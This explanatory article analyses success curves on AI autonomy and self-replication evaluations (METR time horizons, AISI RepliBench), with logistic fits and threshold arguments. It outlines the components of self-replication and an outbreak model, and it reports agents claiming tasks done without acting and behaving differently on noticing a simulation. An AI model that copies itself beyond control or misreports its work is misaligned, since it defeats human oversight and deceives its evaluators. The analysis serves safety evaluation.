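# Success Rates on AI Autonomy and Self-Replication Tests, 2023 to 2026: Do They Point to a Sharp Danger Threshold?

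## What success curves measure and what a sharp threshold would be

Since 2023, evaluators have measured how often AI agents complete long software tasks and the steps of self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of a model and its software on another machine without human help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many developers have committed to using measurements like these to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a danger appears only above some level of capability, the results also bear on whether successive models approach that level gradually or jump past it between one release and the next.

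Whether success rates point to a sharp threshold depends on what one counts, as recent work at the AI company Anthropic illustrates. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models, from GLM-5.2 up, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Across these models, the success rate on single steps would probably rise steadily, while the success rate on complete copies would probably stay low for longer and then climb.

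### Agents, runs and tasks

A language model only produces text. To test it on practical work, evaluators place it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and sends back the result of each action until the model finishes or uses up its allowance. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In a 2023 pilot study, ARC Evals, the group that later became METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), built four agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gave them 12 tasks. One task was to find on Wikipedia how many valid votes Austrians cast in their 2022 presidential election. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

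A score therefore measures the whole agent, not just the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared basic scaffolds with the best ones outside developers had built for a public software benchmark. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the better scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024, when the difference was largest.

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task from a fresh start. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six independent runs per task, and AISI usually makes ten. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the scoring rule. This rate is imprecise for a single task, since an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time will pass all six runs about one time in four. Averages over many tasks are steadier.

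The scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Some tasks yield a score on a continuous scale, and Kwa and colleagues convert these scores to passes and failures with a cut-off at human performance. A run that falls just short then counts the same as one that achieved nothing.

One family of tests consists of long software tasks. In a typical example, the agent must write a short program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from sample files. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes, which is called the task length. For most tasks, METR obtains this figure by paying skilled people to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. Task length measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the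 task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, from one second to 30 hours long. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228, but still only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of interest were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

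The other family covers the steps of self-replication. AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing and running the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. Each of its 20 evaluations tests one component task or a small group of them, such as signing up for a cloud computing account with simulated email and text-message verification. AISI reasons that a model which cannot perform all the component tasks probably cannot self-replicate. It does not claim that a model which can perform them all can self-replicate, because an agent might pass every task separately and still fail an end-to-end test, which requires completing every step in one run.

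Both families measure whether a model can do something when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate in its tests of models released up to October 2025. In practice, though, ability and willingness are hard to separate fully. During the RepliBench tests, some agents reported a task as complete without having taken any action, and others refused after recognising that they were in a simulation. A low success rate can therefore reflect reluctance, so a model's true ability may be higher than its score.

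### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, which makes gains awkward to compare. An agent at 95%, for example, can't make the ten-point gain that would take another agent from 50% to 60%. Statisticians avoid this problem by working with odds, the number of successes per failure. For a success rate p, the odds are p/(1−p), so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a success rate of 50% and have no upper or lower limit.

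| Success rate | Successes to failures | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 | +1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 19 | +2.94 |

On this scale, the steps from 5% to 20% and from 80% to 95% are the same size, and both are slightly larger than the step from 50% to 80%.

When log-odds change in a straight line, the success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve, given by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log-odds. Adding one unit to x always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the success rate depends on the starting point. An agent at 5% moves to about 12.5%, one at 50% to 73%, and one at 95% only to 98%. Steady progress in log-odds therefore looks slow, then fast, then slow again as a percentage, so the steep middle of the curve is no evidence that anything unusual happened to the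 models that crossed it.

Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each agent's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. They took the approach from item response theory, the statistics behind many human exams. Analysts using that theory infer a question's difficulty from people's answers, but METR uses the time humans take to complete the task.

### Three relations called "steep"

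People call three different relations steep, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

A success-by-length curve shows how often one model completes tasks of different lengths. It falls as tasks get longer, because longer tasks are harder. A steep curve means the model completes nearly every task up to a certain length and almost none beyond it. If the curve is shallow, the model fails some short tasks but still completes some long ones. The curve does not show change over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that it also cannot separate what goes wrong during a task from differences between tasks.

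A success-by-release curve shows how successive models perform on a fixed set of tasks. AISI reports that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of its software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and that the best models of mid-2025 completed more than 40%. In log-odds, this is a rise of at least 2.5 in about 20 months. Going from 10% to 90% requires a rise of 4.4, which at that pace would take a little under three years at most. Whether that is gradual or sudden depends on how long it takes to prepare for models that complete 90% of these tasks.

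The remaining relation is between capability and harm potential, the damage a model could do if it or someone using it tried. None of the tests described here measures this relation directly, so estimating it requires an argument or a risk model about what a given ability makes possible.

Potential harm can jump even when success rates rise slowly. Suppose every copy of a self-replicating agent gets two tries at setting up another copy before someone shuts it down. With a success rate of 40% per try, each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, and the line dies out after an average total of about five copies. With a success rate of 60%, each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average, and the average number of copies grows by a fifth in every generation for as long as there are machines to run on. In log-odds, the move from 40% to 60% is less than a fifth of the way from 10% to 90%. Models might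 take several releases to improve that much, and their curves of success against task length might be quite shallow, but the outcome would still change from a nuisance that ends by itself to an outbreak that can keep growing. The calculation leaves out defenders, who would presumably respond to the first outbreak and reduce the number of tries. ARC Evals had a similar worry in 2023, that agents which kept acquiring resources and copying themselves might do damage with no clear upper limit.

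Success curves can also change sharply while harm potential barely rises. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on the cloud sign-up task from 5% to 95% in a single release, and passes almost every task shorter than an hour but fails almost every longer one. Both success curves would then contain a sharp change. But a person who wants such an account for some bad purpose could already open one by hand in ten minutes. The new model saves that person ten minutes per account, so harm potential through this kind of misuse rises only a little.

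### Measuring sharpness

A threshold's sharpness can be measured by its width. If the danger counts as fully present at some chosen level of harm potential, the width is the difference in capability between a model that reaches 10% of that level and a model that reaches 90%. A narrower threshold is sharper. The width can also be stated in months, as the time between the releases of those two models. The same measure works for success rates. Every logistic curve rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of log-odds, so curves differ only in how much capability or time that rise takes.

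The number of months it takes to cross a threshold depends on both its width in capability and how fast capability grows. Suppose harm potential rises from 10% to 90% over four doublings of the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the rise would take 28 months. If the doubling time fell to four months, it would take 16. The spacing of releases also matters. When a threshold is narrower than the gap in capability between two successive models, observers see a leap, whatever the shape of the underlying curve.

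Capability is the harder of the two axes to trust. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it has no natural unit, like degrees for temperature, so the size of any gain depends on the chosen scale. If time horizon were the right scale, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all previous AI progress, because the measured horizon more than doubled. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is slightly more than one doubling, and many doublings came before it.

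The same number of doublings in task length can represent different increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results without assuming that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. They found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A width given in doublings should therefore be reported with its position on the scale. A width given in months means the same thing everywhere on the scale and is more useful for planning safeguards, but it holds only while the pace of progress stays the same.

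People who disagree about the danger largely disagree about this width. On the threshold view, the harm of a given kind that a model can do jumps from little to a great deal once the model passes some level, because it gains the one missing ability that was holding back all the others. If so, the priority is to find that level and have safeguards ready before any model reaches it.

On the graded view, the potential for harm rises with every gain in reliability, because more attempts succeed and more people find them worth making. A threshold set at a particular level of reliability may be a useful signal for action, but the potential for harm does not jump at that level.

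Developers' policies are mostly written in terms of thresholds. Anthropic defines a capability threshold as a level, fixed in advance, that signals a meaningful increase in risk under existing safeguards (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that such levels use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas risk consists of the likelihood and severity of harm.

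Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the graded view as a formula for cyber and biological misuse. Expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm each success causes. If the other two factors stay constant, a model that doubles the success probability doubles the expected harm, and no particular probability marks a sharp threshold. Anterola and colleagues still want fixed thresholds, because outsiders can check whether a company has crossed a common line more easily than they can check its private judgement of a gradually rising risk.

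## How a success curve is fitted and what its slope means

An evaluator has to fit a curve to passes and failures before saying how wide a threshold is. METR has described its method in detail, including a mistake it corrected in March 2026. Readers can work out how steep METR's curves are from the horizons it publishes.

### From tasks to success rates

METR's current suite of 228 tasks has three parts. HCAST, the largest, has 157 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench adds five research engineering tasks, which METR rates at eight hours each. The remaining 66 are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Kwa and colleagues wrote these short tasks to measure models from before 2023 as well.

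Many of the tasks are similar. METR groups them into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each, as Alexander Barry of METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Each task then needs a length. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People often failed the longer tasks. Only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours rather than two and a half. Thomas Kwa of METR says in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that an ordinary average would make the lengths about 25% greater. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the current tasks and relies on an expert's figure instead.

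The task lengths are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths also leave out failed attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Random errors in task length change the steepness of the curve, while an error that multiplies every length by the same factor changes the horizon but not the steepness.

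An automatic scorer then marks each of the agent's runs as a pass or a failure. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of ¼, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family as 16 tasks and counting it as one. Barry found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

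### The curve and its two parameters

METR assumes that an agent's chance of passing a task depends on the task's length in the following way:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the task length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a success rate. The parameters h and β describe the agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−β). The odds halve at β = 1, fall by 43% at β = 0.8, and fall by 34% at β = 0.6. Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2, which makes β about 0.69 times as large for the same curve, so slopes from different papers may need converting before comparison.

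To find h and β, a computer searches for the pair that makes the observed results most probable. In practice it maximises this sum over all tasks:

Σ w (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p))

S is the agent's observed success rate on a task, and w is the task's weight. The sum heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The penalty for a failed run is 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, but 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Each agent's fit uses only that agent's results.

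METR then repeats the fit on thousands of resampled data sets, drawing task families, tasks and runs at random, to see how much the result varies. The variation can be very large. For Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers. At a success rate of 80% the odds are 4, so β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives

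80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon therefore comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and together they determine the slope. β equals ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon.

### Slopes from published horizons

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Their ratio is about 5.5, which has a natural logarithm of 1.70, so β is 1.39/1.70, or about 0.8. The same calculation works for three later models.

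| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 5.1 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.60 |

The first three rows predate a correction to METR's method that would make their curves somewhat steeper. For the models up to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

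These curves are shallow. A curve that fell from 90% to 10% success over a single doubling of task length would have a slope of 6.3, and its 80% horizon would be four-fifths of its 50% horizon. With a curve that steep, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 1 hour 50 minutes instead of 25 minutes.

Putting the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 back into the formula gives the success rates below.

| Task length | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
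|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 40% |

The two agents look equally good on one-minute tasks. Two curves with different slopes always cross, and these cross at about a minute and a half. The formula puts GPT-5 slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on shorter tasks. The newer model seems unlikely to be worse at trivial tasks, which is one reason to be suspicious of the difference in slopes.

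### How many doublings a transition takes

The slope also determines how fast success on tasks of a fixed length rises as models improve. The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so doubling an agent's horizon has the same effect as halving the length of the task. Either change adds β ln 2 to the log-odds of success.

Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% moves the log-odds from −ln 4 to +ln 4, a distance of 2 ln 4, or 4 ln 2. Dividing by β ln 2, the change in log-odds per doubling of the horizon, gives 4/β doublings. Going from 10% to 90% covers a distance of 2 ln 9, which takes about 6.3/β doublings.

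A doubling raises the success rate most when it takes the agent from below 50% to the same distance above it. The gain is then (2^(β/2) − 1)/(2^(β/2) + 1). At β = 0.8, this is about 14 percentage points, from 43% to 57%.

| β | Doublings from 20% to 80% | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Largest gain from one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 14 points |
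| 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 17 points |

For eight-hour tasks and a slope of 0.8, the success rate passes 10% when the 50% horizon is about half an hour, and reaches 90% only when the horizon is about 125 hours. That is a 243-fold increase, or about eight doublings, so even a major release that doubles the horizon would provide only one of them.

The doublings add up in this way only if the slope stays the same from one model to the next. The result describes the average over tasks of a given length, and a single task can go from failure to success much faster.

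### The regularization error and the choice of curve

Statisticians often use regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that keeps a fit from following random noise too closely. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty that grew with β², which pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve a little too flat.

The effect on the 50% horizon depended on the model's strength. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its results mainly fix the upper part of the curve. A flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the 50% horizon tended to come out too short. The 80% horizon came out too short for almost all models. According to Barry, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 50% horizons of earlier models changed less, although their 80% horizons changed more.

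The correction did not remove another cause of flat curves. A logistic curve gives capable agents an almost 100% chance of success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure heavily penalizes a curve that makes these failures very unlikely, so it produces a flatter one, which also changes the predictions for long tasks.

Barry showed how strong the effect is by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Those two horizons imply a slope of between 0.9 and 1, compared with 0.6 for the real data. A few failures on easy tasks are therefore much of the reason the model's curve looks flat.

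Barry then tried about a dozen other ways to draw the curve. Some keep the logistic shape but limit how much failures on easy tasks can distort the fit, for instance by capping success at 99.5%. A Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than a logistic one, so it allows for more failures on easy tasks. A Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, treats failure as an event that may occur during the task. Other methods assume very little about the curve's shape. One is a monotone spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces that can fall but never rise as tasks get longer. Another averages the results of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

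For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's standard fit lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Both changes bring the horizons closer together, which suggests that the standard fit makes recent curves look flatter than they are. For Opus 4.6, the largest changes would put the 50% horizon at a little under eight hours and the 80% horizon at about 2 hours 20 minutes. Even if a single symmetrical curve had both values, success would fall from 80% to 20% over about three and a half doublings of task length, which is a shorter transition than the standard fit gives but not an abrupt one.

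Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. If some tasks that METR lists at two hours really take 30 minutes and others take eight hours, easy and hard tasks are mixed together at the same listed length, and success appears to fall more slowly than it really does. To estimate this effect, Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. For Opus 4.6, this gave horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.77. Barry warns against relying on the exact figures because the extrapolation is very uncertain, but the adjusted slope is close to the one for GPT-5.

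### One slope for all models

Many curves are plausible, so the natural test is which one best predicts results it was not fitted to. Barry removed one task family at a time, fitted each type of curve to an agent's remaining results, and compared its predictions with the agent's actual results on the missing family. Removing whole families mattered because an agent's result on one task reveals a lot about its results on close variations.

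A logistic curve with a single β for all models, so that only h differs between them, gave the best predictions on both measures of error. Barry had started with a milder version, which pulled each model's slope towards the average. Predictions improved as the pull got stronger, and a single shared slope is the limit of strengthening it. Barry's horizons for Opus 4.6 under this fit imply a shared slope of about 0.84. At that value, the success rate falls from 80% to 20% over about 4.8 doublings of task length, and from 90% to 10% over about 7.5.

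Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026 with 26 models, the latest being Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The shared slope beat separate slopes on all but one of 12 measures of predictive quality. A flexible curve, also with the same shape for all models, did better still. When log-odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of task length, this curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. But for the strongest models, it nearly coincides with the straight-line version.

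If the curve has the same shape for all models, progress only shifts it towards longer tasks. An agent's success rate at any task length then depends only on how many doublings separate that length from the agent's horizon. Kwa and colleagues' earlier results are consistent with this. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, so the ratio between them, which determines the slope, hardly changed.

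None of this proves that all models have exactly the same slope. A shared slope can predict better than separate noisy estimates even if the true slopes differ somewhat, and these estimates are very noisy. For example, without the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that difference comes from a few RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.6 passed in nearly every run and Opus 4.5 often failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Because a few tasks can change the horizon this much, a change in slope between two models is weak evidence that anything about their reliability has changed.

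Some people do see a trend in the slopes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the people who attempted METR's tasks, instead of using a fixed success rate, and finds that horizons measured this way grow much faster. Part of its argument is that the models' slopes have been moving towards the human one. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, its author accepted that the trend in β is noisy and preferred to extrapolate the horizon itself. The low slopes of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are weaker evidence of a trend towards flatter curves than they look, because much of the flatness of Opus 4.6 disappears after Barry's adjustments.

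A real trend toward flatter curves as horizons grow would matter for planning, because models would begin to succeed at very long tasks sooner than a shared slope implies and become highly reliable at shorter ones later. For now, the shared slope is the better working assumption because it has done better in tests on unseen data.

### Where two parameters are not enough

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the answers become meaningless near 100%. With the slopes in the table of published horizons, the 99% horizon is 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 19 seconds for the much stronger Opus 4.6. With the shared slope, it is about two minutes for Opus 4.6. The 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the assumption made about β, and METR does not publish it.

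Kwa estimates in METR's note on limitations that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. METR's whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The lack of a proper measurement is a serious gap because some work is only worth handing to an AI agent that succeeds at least 98% of the time.

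The formula also uses one slope for both ends of the curve, so it can't describe them separately. If an agent improves only on the hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer, but thinks the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. A more complicated curve would also be slow to compute, because METR's analysis involves about 300,000 fits, most of them for the confidence intervals.

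No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so there is no data for the curve beyond that length. A model that does well on 30-hour tasks might fail nearly all month-long tasks or almost none of them, and METR would fit the same curve in both cases.

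## How differences between tasks shape the curve

The slopes calculated so far describe average success rates across many tasks. If some tasks are harder for AI than others, the average rises more gently than the success rate on any single task.

Suppose ten tasks each take a person two hours. An agent never solves a given task below a certain level of capability and always solves it above that level, but this switching point differs between tasks. The table gives one set of switching points, with capability measured by the agent's 50% time horizon. I chose them so that the average success rate follows a logistic curve with METR's shared slope of about 0.84.

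| 50% horizon at which the next task switches | Tasks solved out of ten |
|---|---|
| 4 min | 1 |
| 15 min | 2 |
| 32 min | 3 |
| 57 min | 4 |
| 1 h 35 min | 5 |
| 2 h 32 min | 6 |
| 4 h 11 min | 7 |
| 7 h 24 min | 8 |
| 15 h 46 min | 9 |
| 67 h | 10 |

Going from one solved task to nine takes about eight doublings of the horizon, so the average rises gradually even though each task switches abruptly. The slope in this example depends only on how widely the switching points are spread.

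At the other extreme, all ten tasks could be equally hard, so that an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance on each. The average curve would then match the curve for each task. Both cases can produce the same average success rate at every level of capability. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to run the same agent on the same task several times.

### Agreement between runs

METR's results for GPT-5 lie between the two extremes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of them.

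Because of these thirds, the result of one run also helps predict the next. If the agent has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, two runs of the same task both succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if every task were a coin toss. A second run succeeds about 83% of the time after a success, but only about 17% of the time after a failure. Retrying therefore helps much less than the average success rate suggests, including for someone making repeated attempts at harm.

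The pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of the pairings of a task with one of 26 models. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicts about 60% if runs are independent. That prediction is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

Runs launched together may also agree because they use the same servers and hit the same software fault. Ruiqi Zhao checked for this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Zhao found no extra agreement within batches in either of METR's two data releases, but the test was weak. In simulations with a modest excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the excess at most 13% of the time.

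Agreement between one model's runs doesn't show how success on a task changes from one model to the next. Barry's analysis for METR (2026) lists the few RE-Bench tasks that lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon, and these allow a small comparison between models. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. The 50% horizon slightly more than doubled between these models, which should raise the average success rate on tasks of any given length by less than 20 percentage points.

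The four tasks probably exaggerate how abrupt such changes usually are. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems like these. The tasks are also scored on a continuous scale, so a moderate improvement can raise every run above the pass mark. On another public task, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both failed every time.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks that take humans the same time. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time plus a random amount specific to that task. Moss expresses this variation as equivalent human time. For example, a ten-minute task that is unusually hard for AI might be as difficult as an ordinary 50-minute task.

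Tasks of the same length are estimated to vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

Because of this spread, "80% success" can mean two things. Moss's *typical* 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty. The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because, when an agent's success rate is already 80%, a harder task lowers it more than an easier task raises it.

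With a slope of 1, for instance, making the task 4.7 times harder cuts the odds of success from 4 to 0.85, so the success rate falls from 80% to 46%. Making it 4.7 times easier raises the rate only to 95%. The two rates average about 70%. At a success rate of 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the typical and marginal horizons are the same.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Assuming that METR was measuring typical tasks, Moss concluded that its 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

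The assumption was wrong, as Kwa and Barry explained in the discussion below the post. METR fits its curve to the runs on all tasks, including hard ones, so its 80% horizon is closer to the marginal kind. Moss agreed that the original description was mistaken. Barry had also built a model that averages over tasks of different difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, rather than a tenth of them.

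Barry suspected Moss had overestimated the spread, because the data included tasks whose lengths are only estimates, and an error in a task's length looks the same as a difference in its difficulty. Barry said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. The tenfold correction therefore looks unreliable. But the distinction is sound, and it means success on a task of known difficulty changes faster than METR's average curve.

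### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

Average difficulty also need not rise evenly with the logarithm of task length, as Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis showed. The fuller of their two models has two parts:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the agent's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for all agents. The function f converts human time t into average difficulty. It need not be a straight line, but it never decreases as tasks get longer. The two effects allow a task or a family of similar tasks to be harder or easier than others of the same length.

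The model also allows an agent to be unusually good or bad at a particular task. For each task, it draws the agent's success rate from a distribution around the predicted value and uses that rate for every run, which accounts for some of the agreement between runs. Nguyen and Fithian then average over the spread of difficulties to get a curve of success rate against task length.

Because f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a model with a horizon of about 4 minutes and one with a horizon of about 15 minutes have similar predicted success rates at every task length Nguyen and Fithian plot, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Horizons therefore grew through this range with little added capability.

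The flat stretch matters most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many from around the time of GPT-4. For some, the new 50% horizon lies outside METR's original 95% confidence interval.

METR's published horizons don't show a jump through this range because METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore tracks ability well, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate. Steady gains in ability through this range produce a sudden increase in the length of tasks a model can complete.

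Something similar could happen beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate there. If f has another flat stretch between, say, one week and two months, a small gain in ability could carry models across it. A steep stretch would slow the horizon's growth even if ability kept improving.

### Why success falls with length

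Several researchers have tried to explain the shape of METR's curves by what happens during a task. If long tasks fail because small errors accumulate, a modest gain in reliability at each step could greatly improve the final result. If they fail because of one very hard step, progress depends on learning that step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of the first explanation. Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, in every minute of a task, where task length is the time a person would need. The success rate is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

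A constant hazard would arise if a task consisted of many similar subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. The 80% horizon would then be about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to that prediction given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the published ratio is about 0.1.

The success rates of people who attempted METR's tasks didn't fit a constant hazard either. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that averaging over people of different skill would have the same effect. In a footnote, Ord warned that averaging over tasks with different hazards could also distort the curves of AI agents.

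*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops the second explanation, that long tasks are hard mainly because they are more likely to contain one very difficult subtask. In its model, the task and the agent each draw a set of random numbers, with more draws for a longer task or a stronger agent, and whichever has the highest number wins. This produces exactly a logistic curve with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and errors in task length could explain why most were below 1. Ord replied that a more natural model would require the agent to pass every subtask, with some subtasks harder than others. He described the constant hazard model as a first approximation for other models to improve on.

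Hamilton (2026) then let the hazard change during the task by fitting Weibull curves, which have an extra shape parameter, k. The hazard falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, stays constant when k is 1, and rises when k is above 1. The fitted value was below 1 for every model, typically between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The fitted value showed no clear trend as models improved.

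Taken at face value, this means an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task. The result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A falling hazard implies higher success rates than the original half-life model on tasks well beyond the 50% horizon, and lower rates on much shorter ones.

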